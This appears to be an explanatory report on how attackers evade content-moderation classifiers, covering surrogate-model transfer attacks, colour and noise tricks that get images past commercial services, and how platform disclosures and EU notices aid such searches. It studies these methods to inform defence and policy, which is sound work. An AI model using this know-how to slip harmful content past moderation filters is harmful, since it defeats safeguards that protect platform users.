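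Attackers can also adapt to stateful detection, and in tests published in 2023, adapted attacks defeated the defences they targeted. One approach is to make successive queries less alike so that the detector no longer connects them, but the attacker then learns less from each comparison. If two posts differ in ten words rather than one, any of the ten could have changed the outcome.

How well this would work on a social network depends partly on how much of the text the attack changes. BERT-ATTACK changed about 3% of the characters in a news article, so even a simple comparison would be enough to recognize the next version. Simple TREPAT changed more than half of the characters in a propaganda sentence, so a detector would have to compare meanings to connect the versions. Meta matches new posts with removed ones, which could catch some of these repeats, but not a series of posts that the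 classifier had accepted.

A detector that compares meanings would also find many similar posts from honest users. People delete a post and publish it again to correct a typo, and thousands may share the same headline or slogan on the same day. A platform can more easily tell an attacker from these users when the posts all come from one account, because an honest user is unlikely to post 40 versions of a sentence. If the attacker sends each version from a different account, the platform has to find those 40 posts among everyone else's, and a rule strict enough to catch them could block many people who are only repeating the news.

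## Substitutes for access to the platform's own classifier

An attacker who posts 40 versions of a sentence risks losing the account and gives the platform 40 similar posts to notice. Testing the versions on a private surrogate model avoids both problems, because the attacker posts only the result. The attack works only if the result transfers, meaning the wording that fools the surrogate also fools the platform's classifier.

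### Training a surrogate

A user of the film site could collect posts from film forums, mark the ones that give away an ending and train a small classifier on them. Suppose this surrogate accepts "The nurse secretly finished off the old count." The user posts the sentence and the site removes it, because its own classifier scores it 0.72 and the threshold is 0.5. By searching on the surrogate, the user submitted one post to the site instead of dozens, but found a weakness that the site's classifier doesn't share.

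A surrogate usually matches the target more closely if the attacker trains it on the target's responses, a method known as model stealing. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HateBench* on three hate speech detectors: Google's Perspective, the moderation service that OpenAI offered at the time, and TweetHate, a model that anyone can download. They trained surrogates built on BERT and RoBERTa to reproduce each detector's responses to about 5,800 texts, half of them hateful. They then ran TextFooler against the surrogate to alter 120 hateful texts, and submitted each result to the real detector once. In the table, agreement is the share of ordinary texts on which the surrogate and target gave the same decision.

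| Target | Fooled by direct attack | BERT surrogate: agreement | BERT surrogate: transfer | RoBERTa surrogate: agreement | RoBERTa surrogate: transfer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 97% | 95% | 38% | 96% | 47% |
| OpenAI's older service | 97% | 93% | 25% | 94% | 33% |
| TweetHate | 98% | 93% | 21% | 96% | 50% |

The altered texts fooled the surrogates 96% to 100% of the time but the targets at most half the time, even though the surrogates agreed with their targets on at least 93% of texts. The search selects wordings that the surrogate misclassifies, and the target misclassifies only some of them. Agreement on ordinary texts is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack transfers to the target. The two surrogates for TweetHate differed by about two percentage points in agreement and by 29 in transfer.

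Some of the transferred texts that fooled the detectors had probably lost their original meaning. When Shen and colleagues used TextFooler directly on the detectors, annotators judged that 73% to 93% of the altered texts were still as hateful as the originals. If the lowest figure, for Perspective, also held for transferred texts, the best success rate against Perspective would fall from 47% to about 35%.

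The count of one query per text also excludes the roughly 5,800 queries used to train each surrogate. Spread over 120 texts, these add about 49 queries per text, still far fewer than the 207 to 329 that the direct attacks needed. Someone with only one text to publish would use fewer queries by attacking the target directly.

Stealing a model through an ordinary account would be almost impossible. X limits such accounts to 50 original posts a day, so 5,800 posts would take nearly four months, and about half of them would be hate speech that the platform should remove. Using 100 texts instead of 5,800 reduced transfer to TweetHate from 50% to 23%, so a smaller collection is less effective but not useless.

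Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, replacing OpenAI's older service with its newer one, omni-moderation. On a new sample of texts, transfer rates ranged from 21% to 53%. The highest rate in any test was 64%, against TweetHate, when the search also used the surrogate's gradients.

They also found that the original study used inconsistent thresholds. Shen and colleagues selected texts that scored above 0.055 on OpenAI's older detector but counted an attack as successful if the score was below 0.37, so six of the 120 texts counted as evasions before anyone had changed them. With a fresh sample chosen using consistent thresholds, success rates in the direct attacks were about six percentage points lower on average, but the overall pattern of results did not change.

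### What makes an attack transfer

Attacks transfer better when the surrogate is similar to the target, but the two can be similar in several ways. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these kinds of similarity by training 60 detectors of manipulated faces. The detectors covered every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (the general training that comes before the specific task) and five sets of training images. The researchers altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector in turn, then tested the altered images on the other 59.

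The first attack, AutoAttack, combines several standard methods. The second, CW-EOT, searches for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise, and it aims well past the threshold rather than just beyond it. Each attack fooled the detector it was designed on more than 99% of the time. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7% of the time on average and CW-EOT 20%. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the transfer success rate was when the surrogate and target shared a feature, compared with otherwise similar pairs that did not.

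| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every feature the substitute shared with the target helped, but how the features ranked depended on the attack. An attacker who knows only the target's network design would gain most with AutoAttack, while one who has similar training data would gain much more with CW-EOT.

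An attacker can also alter the same image on many surrogates, hoping that one version works. Mamede and colleagues calculated that at least one version would work 64% of the time on average, excluding surrogates that had the target's exact design or its complete training set. They call this an upper bound because the attacker doesn't know in advance which version will succeed. The detectors and attacks in this experiment gave 60 or 80 versions of each image, and posting them one by one until the platform accepted one could lead to the rejections that the surrogates were meant to avoid.

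Some attacks, which Suya and colleagues call hybrid attacks, combine the two approaches. The attacker uses the surrogate's result as the starting point for a search on the target, or uses the target's responses to improve the surrogate. Either method can reduce the number of queries needed.

The surrogate and the target also need similar definitions of prohibited content. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, altered texts to fool BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and then submitted them to Llama Guard 2, a moderation model openly released by Meta. Some of the classifiers were trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, which includes ordinary rudeness, and others on machine-generated statements about minority groups. Only 2% to 3% of the attacks on the first set of classifiers transferred, compared with 8% to 15% of the attacks on the second.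 Among hateful statements alone, which are the ones relevant to moderation, the rate was 31% to 42%.

Llama Guard 2's rules don't cover ordinary rudeness, and it caught only about 6.5% of the toxic Wikipedia comments before anyone altered them. Most would have passed without any attack, so the low rate for these comments doesn't mean that the model resisted the attacks.

### Models built on the same base

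Developers usually build a moderation classifier by fine-tuning an existing base model, such as BERT or Llama, which means training it further on examples of prohibited and permitted posts. If fine-tuning leaves the base model's weaknesses in place, an attacker could find them in the public base model and use them against every classifier built on it.

Research on image models supports this argument. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples transferred better between a model and its fine-tuned version than between independently trained models. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reported that models for tasks such as captioning inherited weaknesses from open base models, sometimes even when the surrogate had a different design. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found in more than 20,000 comparisons that an attacker with only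 the base model's weights did almost as well as one with the target itself.

The average transfer rates of 7% and 20% in the deepfake experiment look much less alarming, but they come mostly from pairs of detectors that started from different weights, since two detectors shared starting weights only if both their design and pretraining matched. Together, these results suggest that a shared base model is a serious weakness when the attacker can identify and download it, and that a merely similar model is far less useful to the attacker.

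Attackers can't always identify the model behind a classifier or get a copy of it. OpenAI says omni-moderation is built on GPT-4o, but it has not published GPT-4o's weights. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) points out that Amazon and Google disclose too little about their image services for outsiders to tell what they are built on. The argument that attackers can guess a popular design is stronger for small platforms, which are more likely to use a public model, than for companies that train their own.

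Defences can also give classifiers shared weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with others trained on adversarial examples. Attacks transferred better among the adversarially trained classifiers, even when their designs differed, but poorly outside that group. Such training makes a classifier harder to fool directly, but if many companies adopt it, an attack that works on one of their models may be more likely to work on the others.

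### Openly released moderation models

A small platform can run an openly released moderation model on its own computers, see every score, set its own threshold and fine-tune the model on its own rules. It doesn't have to send users' posts to another company, and the model doesn't change unless the platform changes it. But the platform needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain the system, so a commercial service may still be easier.

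Auditors benefit because they can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Becker and colleagues reran TextFooler on TweetHate with the original texts and got the same 97.5% success rate and average of 207 queries as Shen and colleagues. They couldn't repeat the attacks on OpenAI's older detector because OpenAI had retired it. They also couldn't tell whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the first study, so a change in the model could have caused any difference in its results.

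Access to the weights lets researchers look for the source of a weakness as well as measure it. Llama Guard 2 has 1,024 attention heads, components that control how parts of a text influence one another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched them off one at a time and found that switching off one particular head raised the model's accuracy on adversarial examples from 3% to 41%. They did not measure the effect on its accuracy on ordinary texts.

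Their results for a smaller model, a RoBERTa classifier of Wikipedia comments, are a reason for caution. Switching off two of its attention heads raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 87 percentage points when a tenth of the examples were toxic, but by only 10 points when nine tenths were. This mostly stopped the classifier from mistaking harmless comments for toxic ones and did much less to help it catch disguised abuse.

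The same access helps attackers. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, using its gradients, they changed 80% of its decisions on statements about minorities, compared with 8% to 15% when the attacks were transferred from other models. If a platform uses an unmodified published model, an attacker who knows this can download an exact copy. The attacker may still not know the threshold, but can allow for that by lowering the score further than seems necessary.

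A platform that fine-tunes the model first is better protected, though the research on image models suggests that the original may still be an effective surrogate. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not test a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, so it is uncertain how much fine-tuning would protect a text classifier.

### What customers of moderation services see

Platforms without their own classifier can send posts to a commercial service and act on its response. The descriptions of the three image services below come from Alecci and colleagues. The description of Perspective comes from Becker and colleagues, who could still use it with a free key for their 2026 study.

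| Service | Content | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Text and images | An overall decision, plus a decision and a confidence score for each category |
| Amazon Rekognition | Images | Specific labels, such as "Graphic Violence", each with a confidence score |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | Images | A likelihood band for each of five categories, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
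| Google Perspective | Text | A score between 0 and 1 |

Customers need this detail because a threshold that suits one service or community may be wrong for another. Becker and colleagues tested thresholds on nine hate speech detectors and found that the best values differed widely. TweetHate's performance barely changed across a broad range of thresholds, while Perspective and omni-moderation quickly performed worse on either side of their best thresholds.

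The thresholds that work best overall can work poorly for a particular group. With the thresholds that performed best on the whole collection, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 others. One text that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". The problem disappeared when Becker and colleagues returned to the thresholds from the original study. A forum for gay users could find and correct such a problem by comparing the scores of harmless and hateful posts. If the service returned only decisions, the forum could do little except complain to the provider.

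Someone who posts on that forum sees none of these scores and has to publish each version of a text, wait for the forum's response and risk a ban. A customer can submit any text, repeat it with one word changed and get an immediate answer without publishing anything. But a poster can also become a customer. OpenAI and Google both gave Becker and colleagues free access, limited to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a minute for omni-moderation and one request a second for Perspective. At that speed, TextFooler needed an average of 322 queries and a little over five minutes to attack a text on Perspective. Making 322 original posts on X would take more than six days.

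If the forum uses the same commercial service, the attacker can query the forum's own classifier and no longer depends on transfer. Hiding scores from posters then protects very little. The attacker still has to learn or guess which service the forum uses and its threshold, and the forum may have other checks. For a large platform with its own classifiers, the commercial service is only a surrogate.

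The forum can't detect this kind of search, because the queries never reach it. Only the provider could notice hundreds of similar texts from one customer. Shen and colleagues recommend that detector operators watch for such patterns, especially while an attacker is collecting responses to train a surrogate.

### Altering images without a model

Some attacks on images need neither a score nor a surrogate. In a study from July 2026, Alecci and colleagues applied seven simple transformations to images and submitted the results to omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. Three changed the colours in a fixed way, two blurred the image and two added random noise. Ordinary image software can apply all seven, and none requires knowing how the classifier works.

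To compare the services, the researchers used 1,000 pornographic images and counted only those that a service had flagged before any change. An attack succeeded if the service judged the altered image safe. Because blur and noise can destroy an image, the researchers applied the strongest blur or noise that kept its structural similarity to the original above a chosen limit, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table's noise figures use a limit of 0.6.

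| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images flagged before any change | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Most effective colour change | 44% | 6% | 8% |
| Other two colour changes | 2–3% | About 1% | 1–4% |
| One type of noise | 46% | 32% | 30% |

The study gives no overall failure rate, which would hide the differences between transformations. Two of the colour changes did very little. The third got 44% of the images past Amazon's service but only 6% past Google's, so a transformation that often works on one service may rarely work on another. The noise got roughly a third to a half of the images past each service, although it also altered them more.

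The comparison between services depends partly on how the researchers turned each response into a decision. For OpenAI, they used the service's overall decision. For Amazon, they counted an image as unsafe if the service returned any moderation label, and for Google, if it rated at least one category "likely" or "very likely". A Google customer who also acted on lower ratings would catch more of the altered images but would also wrongly remove more images.

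Alecci and colleagues also tested omni-moderation on other images. The most effective colour change got 35% of flagged images past the classifier in a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images, and 21% in a collection of memes. Images of self-harm were the easiest to disguise. The rates may be higher because many of these images originally scored only just above OpenAI's threshold, while the pornographic images were more clear-cut, but the study doesn't report the scores.

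OpenAI's documentation lists hate as a category for text only, so a hateful picture with no nudity, violence or self-harm may pass omni-moderation without alteration. Omni-moderation flagged 11.5% of the unaltered memes, though this doesn't measure its accuracy because the collection includes harmless memes.

In a further test on the pornographic images, the researchers gradually increased the blur or noise in each image until omni-moderation's decision changed. Noise eventually worked on nearly every image and blur on 86% to 89%. The test set no limit on how much an image could be degraded, so some of the images that succeeded may no longer have shown anything recognizable. It also needed a response from the service at every step.

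The results at a fixed similarity limit are more relevant to a platform because the attacker submits each image only once. The platform has no series of queries to detect, and withholding the score makes no difference. Apruzzese and colleagues found something similar in phishing pages, where the most common tricks included blurring and cropping a logo.

If each altered image has a 30% chance of passing and the platform restricts an account after seven violations, an attacker can expect to get only about three images through before the seventh removal. At 8%, the attacker can expect to get less than one through. Those odds may satisfy someone with a single image, but a spammer would need many accounts. Other users can still recognize the images that pass and report them.

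Defenders can prepare for known transformations by including altered images in the training data or by checking each upload again after reversing a colour change. Alecci and colleagues recommend combining such checks, with human review of uncertain cases, and warn against using any of the three services as the only safeguard. Each additional check costs money on every upload, and the small platforms most likely to depend on a free service are the least able to afford it.

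## Why platforms disclose little

A forum that uses OpenAI's moderation service receives a score for each post in every category. Large social networks don't show users their classifiers' scores, and they tell the public little about the classifiers themselves. They publish a good deal about moderation, but most of it covers their rules and enforcement totals rather than their models.

### What platforms publish and what they withhold

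Large platforms publish their policies, the number of posts they remove, the share of those that automated systems found, and a general description of how those systems work. They usually withhold the scores of individual posts, the thresholds, the model designs, the training data, and error rates for particular rules or languages.

Platforms tend to publish figures about their successes. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) collects several. YouTube reported that machine learning had flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism. Facebook claimed to remove 99.6% of terrorist propaganda proactively, though it published removal totals only for al-Qaeda and ISIS. A figure like YouTube's measures how the removed videos were found, so it would be just as high if thousands of them were news reports removed by mistake.

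Platforms' descriptions of their models leave out the most important numbers, such as the score that triggers automatic removal. In 2018 Facebook said a tool scored posts by how likely they were to violate its terrorism policies, and reviewers saw the highest-scoring posts first. The tool removed a post on its own only when its confidence was high enough to make it more accurate than the reviewers. Facebook didn't disclose that threshold, and TikTok's "high degree of confidence" doesn't specify one either.

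Gorwa and colleagues had to rely on press releases, technical reports and journalism, and could not establish whether anyone audited these systems or what rate of wrongful removals the companies considered acceptable. Platforms have since published some error figures under EU reporting rules, such as Facebook's precision of 96%. But a classifier can work well on nudity and badly on hate speech in Burmese, and a single figure for the whole platform doesn't show the difference.

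### Stated reasons and suspected ones

Companies readily cite the risk of evasion as a reason for secrecy. Reddit, for example, made its code public but withheld a part called "vote fuzzing" so that spam bots couldn't manipulate its ratings. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) mention this case in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* and find the same argument outside social media. The US tax authority won't tell taxpayers the score it uses to help decide whether to audit them, and police forces have refused to discuss their phone-tracking devices in court.

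Companies also claim trade secrets, often alongside concerns about attackers, because a published model could help a competitor as well as an attacker. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) write in *The Algorithm Game* that credit-scoring companies guard their models against both. When an American consumer group sought the scoring models of four insurers, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets. Gorwa and colleagues note a common criticism that companies use such claims to deflect responsibility. Trade secrets are also an issue when researchers request platform data under EU law.

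Outsiders can infer two more practical reasons. Platforms change their models often, so a detailed description may soon be out of date, and even the engineers may be unable to explain why a post scored 0.93 rather than 0.88. Bambauer and Zarsky list frequent changes and complexity among the tactics designers can use against gaming, and add that machine learning tends to involve both anyway. Neither reason would stop a company from publishing last quarter's thresholds and error rates.

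Critics suspect that companies have motives they have little reason to admit. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision makers can exaggerate the threat of gaming to avoid accountability, save money or cover up bias. They recommend particular caution when the decision maker is subject to laws against discrimination. An error rate for each group of users could become evidence in a lawsuit. Gorwa and colleagues add that automation makes decisions seem scientifically impartial and therefore harder to contest. These arguments are based on incentives and don't show what motivated any particular company.

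Honest and self-serving motives for secrecy are also hard to separate. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a weak model is easier to game, so the threat of gaming is often real in the same cases where a company would like to hide that weakness. They call the threat a "convenient excuse" for secrecy in those cases. For example, a platform whose classifier misses misspelled insults has a good security reason not to disclose the flaw, but disclosure would also embarrass it.

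### When disclosure helps an attacker

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is meant to measure. Attaching a fitness tracker to a dog games a health score, but starting to exercise does not. By this definition, a user of the film site who rewords a spoiler is gaming the classifier. Publishing the rule against spoilers mostly helps users who follow it by deleting the ending.

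Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under fairly narrow conditions. The algorithm must rely on features that are only loosely connected to what it should measure. People must be able to change those features, know enough about how the algorithm combines them, and gain enough to make the change worthwhile. For example, a short applicant for a job stacking shelves can't benefit from knowing that the employer prefers tall people. Canadian banks can publish the criteria they use to assess mortgages because applicants can't easily alter their income or employment.

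Posts are much easier to alter. The user writes every word the classifier processes and can freely replace "theft" with "pilfering". If the film site revealed that its classifier gave great weight to "confesses", users could avoid the word immediately. Other information that platforms use is harder to change. A spammer who learns that new accounts get closer scrutiny still has to wait for an account to age or buy an old one.

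Cofone and Strandburg argue that complexity also makes gaming harder, because a list of features is of little use to someone who doesn't know how a model combines them, and changing the outcome may require many coordinated changes. This is convincing when a person has to plan the changes from a written description, but an attacker who can test variants doesn't need to understand the model. Guo and colleagues' attacks on short film reviews usually succeeded within 50 queries, using only the model's decisions.

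Cofone and Strandburg were mainly concerned with decisions about parole, credit and jobs, where nobody can make many attempts in quick succession. They acknowledge that some disclosures aren't possible for deep learning models that process raw data, but say such models are rarely used for the decisions they discuss. Some moderation classifiers do take raw text or images as input, so Cofone and Strandburg's conclusions apply only partly to moderation.

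Their most useful point is that platforms can disclose some details and withhold others. Together with the attack results described earlier, this suggests roughly the following.

| Information disclosed | Value to an attacker | Value to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each post | High: guides a search | Users see how close a decision was |
| Model weights | High: allows unlimited private testing | Auditors can repeat tests exactly |
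| Full training data | Considerable: helps train a surrogate | Researchers can look for bias and gaps |
| Error rates by rule and language | Some: reveals weak spots | The public sees who bears the mistakes |
| Threshold | Low without the scores | Outsiders can compare how strictly a platform treats different groups |
| What the classifier learned to predict | Very low | Critics can ask whether it is the right target |

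The last row follows from an argument about parole. Suppose an algorithm predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, but the parole board wants to know whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime. Disclosing this substitution lets the public question whether arrests are a fair measure, and it doesn't help prisoners get a better score. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision makers should generally disclose what their models predict.

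Google's Perspective is a comparable example in moderation. According to Gorwa and colleagues, its original model learned from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, which paid workers had labelled for personal attacks and harassment. This lets critics ask whether arguments between Wikipedia editors are a good guide to abuse elsewhere. An attacker learns little from this about which wording will pass, although a copy of the comments would help train a surrogate.

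Perspective also shows that public scores can help both people who look for a classifier's errors and people who attack it. Soon after Perspective's release, people found that it rated the single word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and "I love führer" as only 3% toxic. Other researchers used the same access to generate adversarial examples automatically. If Google had hidden the scores to prevent such attacks, it would also have made the errors much harder to find.

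Secrecy does little against simple tricks that anyone can think of. In March 2019 a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Within 24 hours, users tried to upload copies at least 1.5 million times, some with watermarks or other edits. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of these at upload, but not the other 300,000 or so. It relied mainly on matching rather than classification. Many people may have shared edited copies without intending to evade anything, but those who did intend to needed no inside information.

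The people a platform most wants to stop may also be the best placed to discover its hidden rules. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that large drug-smuggling operations know more than innocent travellers about where police stop cars, because they remember where their drivers got into trouble. A spam operation with thousands of accounts can likewise learn from its removals, while someone who has lost one post can only guess why.

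Fooling a classifier is not always harmful. Cofone and Strandburg argue that it can correct an error when the algorithm measures the wrong thing. Gorwa and colleagues recount that YouTube's automated systems removed thousands of videos in which activists had documented atrocities in the Syrian civil war. An activist who altered such a video to keep it online would be fooling the classifier, but would also bring the outcome closer to YouTube's rules if those rules allowed the footage.

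### Secrecy as a security measure

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily replace, should need to stay hidden. Engineers have since applied this principle to computer security in general. Secret designs tend to leak, and outsiders can't report flaws in a system they can't examine.

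The principle is a good argument against relying on keeping a model's design secret. Attackers can often guess which public model a small platform has used, and former employees of a large platform know how its systems work. A company that assumes its design is known will also test its classifiers against stronger attackers.

But a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key. A good cipher stays secure even when its design is known, because there are more possible keys than any computer could try. An attacker who has a classifier's weights can search privately for posts it gets wrong, without publishing any of them. If the weights leak, the platform has to retrain the model, which takes far more work than changing a key and may not be enough, since attacks often transfer between related models. The threshold is as easy to change as a key, but it protects little once an attacker can see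 the scores.

Hiding a classifier's weights and scores forces an attacker to send queries and risk losing accounts, so it protects the classifier much more than hiding its general design does.

### Meta's confidence thresholds

Meta's thresholds became public in October 2023 through a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023). The report said that hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and managers made the automatic filters stricter. Meta lowered the threshold for offensive content from 80% to 40%, according to Ynetnews' summary of the report, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. Violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. A spokesperson said this was because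 more of the comments from there broke the rules.

At those settings, the filters would have caught a comment that scored 30% if it came from the Palestinian territories but not if it came from Israel. If the scores were accurate probabilities, which they often aren't, seven in ten such comments would not have broken any rules. Employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff, and one complained that Meta's actions contradicted its public statements. Meta had pledged to apply its policies equally around the world.

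The numbers were of little use for evasion. Someone who knew that the threshold was 25% still couldn't see a comment's score, and another classifier's scores wouldn't be on the same scale. At most, a person with accounts in several countries learned which one to avoid. For everyone else, the report revealed a difference in treatment that no list of removed posts could have proved. It also gave politicians something specific to ask about, and US Senator Warren's office cited it in a letter to Meta.

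Lower thresholds also affected posts on Facebook and Instagram. A statement quoted in Jewish Business News' *Meta Facebook Sort of Apologizes to Israel for Censoring Posts* (2023) confirms that Meta temporarily lowered them for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the company had not restored the earlier levels by 11 December, two months after the attack. In one case, Meta removed a post and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review, according to JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023). Such users can argue that their post follows the rules, but they can't object to a lower threshold they don't know about.

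Meta did announce another change during the same period that was more useful to an attacker. It stopped giving strikes for posts it removed automatically as matches with known prohibited videos, so people could try altered copies of a banned video at less risk to their accounts. The Oversight Board said the purpose was to avoid punishing users too heavily for mistaken removals. Meta evidently thought this worth the risk of helping some evaders.

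In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before removing posts, and would act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta gave no thresholds, but it did disclose that its automatic systems would no longer look for minor violations such as mild insults, which is probably more useful than a threshold to someone planning one. Both announcements suggest that Meta will accept some risk of evasion when it wants to explain a policy. They weaken the argument that thresholds in particular have to stay secret, though they don't show why Meta withholds them.

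### Published code at X

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. It left out code that it said could endanger users' safety or privacy, or weaken its defences against bad actors. The release included training code for four classifiers, which detected sexual images, sexual text, toxic language and abuse. Twitter said it kept its other safety models and rules private because people try to get around them.

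Training code shows how engineers built a classifier but not what it learned. Without the training data or the finished weights, nobody could calculate the score Twitter would give a post. An attacker could use the code to build a surrogate more like Twitter's classifier but would still need suitable data. For the same reason, researchers couldn't use the code to measure how often the classifiers were wrong or which users they affected most.

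In January 2026 X published code for a newer recommendation system built on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. This code also covers how X ranks posts for its main feed. Such code can show that a feed excludes posts marked as violent without showing how a classifier identifies them, so publishing it can make a platform look much more open about its moderation than it is.

### The case for disclosure

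Users want to know why a post disappeared so they can correct it or appeal. Researchers need information about many decisions, because individual complaints rarely reveal a cause. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship on Facebook and Instagram after 7 October, from more than 60 countries, and concluded that Meta was systematically silencing support for Palestinians. It acknowledged that the cases were not necessarily representative. The cases also couldn't show the extent to which lower thresholds, the rules themselves or misclassification had contributed. The Columbia Journalism Review described similar complaints, including one about Instagram marking a Palestinian flag emoji as potentially offensive, and asked whether they amounted to a coordinated attempt at silencing.

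Gorwa and colleagues argue for minimum standards that would let users and experts understand how platforms make such decisions. They cite the Santa Clara Principles, which a group of civil society organisations and academics published in 2018. The group asked companies to publish the number of posts removed and accounts suspended, tell each affected user the reason, and let users appeal to a person who had not made the first decision.

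Under a 2021 revision of the principles, companies should explain when they use automated systems and the main criteria those systems apply, and should publish accuracy rates for different languages and kinds of content. They need not publish model weights or the score of every post. They may also make exceptions to the duty to notify users, for example for spam and phishing, if their rules state these exceptions clearly. Most of the requested disclosures would therefore be of little use to an attacker. Accuracy by language is the main exception, since it could show abusers which languages have the weakest enforcement, but people wrongly silenced in those languages have the most to gain from its publication.

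More disclosure doesn't guarantee better understanding. Akkanat-Öztürk (2025) argues in *Beyond Disclosure* that platforms often meet their legal duties with long, generic or highly technical reports that offer little insight. The paper's survey evidence concerns privacy notices in Turkey, where nearly half of the users who read them didn't understand them because they were too long or complex. Moderation reports may be no easier for ordinary users, but journalists, researchers and regulators can use a precise figure even if most users never read it, as they did with Meta's 25%.

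## What EU law tells the user whose post is restricted

In the European Union, a platform that restricts a post must tell the author and give a reason. The duty comes from the Digital Services Act, an October 2022 regulation that EUR-Lex (2026), the official database of EU law, lists as in force. Anyone with an account can receive these explanations, including someone testing wordings against the classifier. The act doesn't list the confidence score among the required disclosures, but the explanations still make some kinds of search easier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to ask how a company reached an automated decision about them.

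### Which restrictions require an explanation

Article 17 of the act (Council of the European Union, 2022) applies to every hosting service, meaning any service that stores information for its users. The service must send a statement of reasons when it restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. Restrictions covered are removing, blocking or demoting a post, stopping payments, suspending all or part of the service, and suspending or closing the account. The statement is due by the date the restriction begins, if the service has the user's electronic contact details.

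The duty to report demotion is the most useful to an attacker, who might otherwise mistake a demoted post for an accepted one. The act's recitals, which introduce it and explain its purpose, expressly include shadow banning, in which a platform limits a user's visibility without the user knowing. If a platform complies and a post stays up without a notice, its author can infer that the platform has not demoted it for breaking the rules. The post may still reach few people, because a recommendation system may rank it low after predicting that it will interest few users, and Article 17 doesn't cover this kind of ordinary ranking.

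Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the recitals describe as content that someone spreads by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Spam operations often have the most accounts and can therefore make the most queries. But the exception lets a platform demote their posts without telling them, so a spammer can't be sure that a post passed the classifier just because it stays up.

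The exception covers only commercial content, so as worded, a network of fake accounts that spreads political falsehoods would still be entitled to explanations. Platforms can also apply it only when they recognize the deception. A spammer who posts slowly from convincing accounts may receive the same notices as an ordinary user.

### What the statement must contain

| Required information | Use to an attacker |
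|---|---|
| Type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Confirms the decision and distinguishes removal from demotion |
| Facts behind the decision, including whether a report of illegal content prompted it | Helps separate other users' reports from the platform's own checks |
| Any use of automated means to detect the post or decide what to do with it | Suggests whether a person made the decision |
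| The law or term of service that the post broke, and why | Suggests which classifier to evade, and perhaps which passage to change |
| Ways to challenge the decision | Opens a slow route to a second judgement |

The list doesn't include a score, threshold or model name. It is only a minimum, so a user could argue that the score is one of the facts behind an automated decision, but this isn't explicit in the text.

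Knowing the rule helps when a platform runs many classifiers. The film site might remove a review of a horror film because a violence classifier reacted to the description of a murder. Without the notice, the author might suspect the plot details and waste several posts rewording the wrong sentence.

The information about reports and automation helps an attacker work out whether the classifier was responsible for a removal. If a notice describes a human decision, the attacker can disregard that result when testing how the classifier responds to different wording. However, the act specifically requires the platform to mention a report only if it concerns illegal content. Someone who reports a spoiler is complaining about a breach of the site's terms, so the notice may not mention the report.

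The explanation of why a post breaks a rule could save an attacker the most queries. Ranking the words of a typical news article in the BODEGA benchmark takes BERT-ATTACK around 700 queries. If a statement identified the offending sentence, and the classifier had reacted to that sentence, the ranking might take only about 25. The act requires statements to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but not to identify a passage.

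### What a user learns from a removed post

Suppose the film site removes posts that score above 0.9 and demotes those between 0.5 and 0.9. A user tries four versions of the spoiler about the poisoned count. The table shows what the user could observe with and without the notices Article 17 requires.

| Text | Hidden score | Without notices | With notices |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The nurse secretly poisoned the old count. | 0.95 | Gone | Removed automatically under the spoiler rule |
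| The carer secretly poisoned the old count. | 0.91 | Gone | Removed automatically under the spoiler rule |
| The nurse secretly finished off the old count. | 0.72 | Still up | Demoted automatically under the spoiler rule |
| The nurse secretly finished off the old nobleman. | 0.47 | Still up | No notice |

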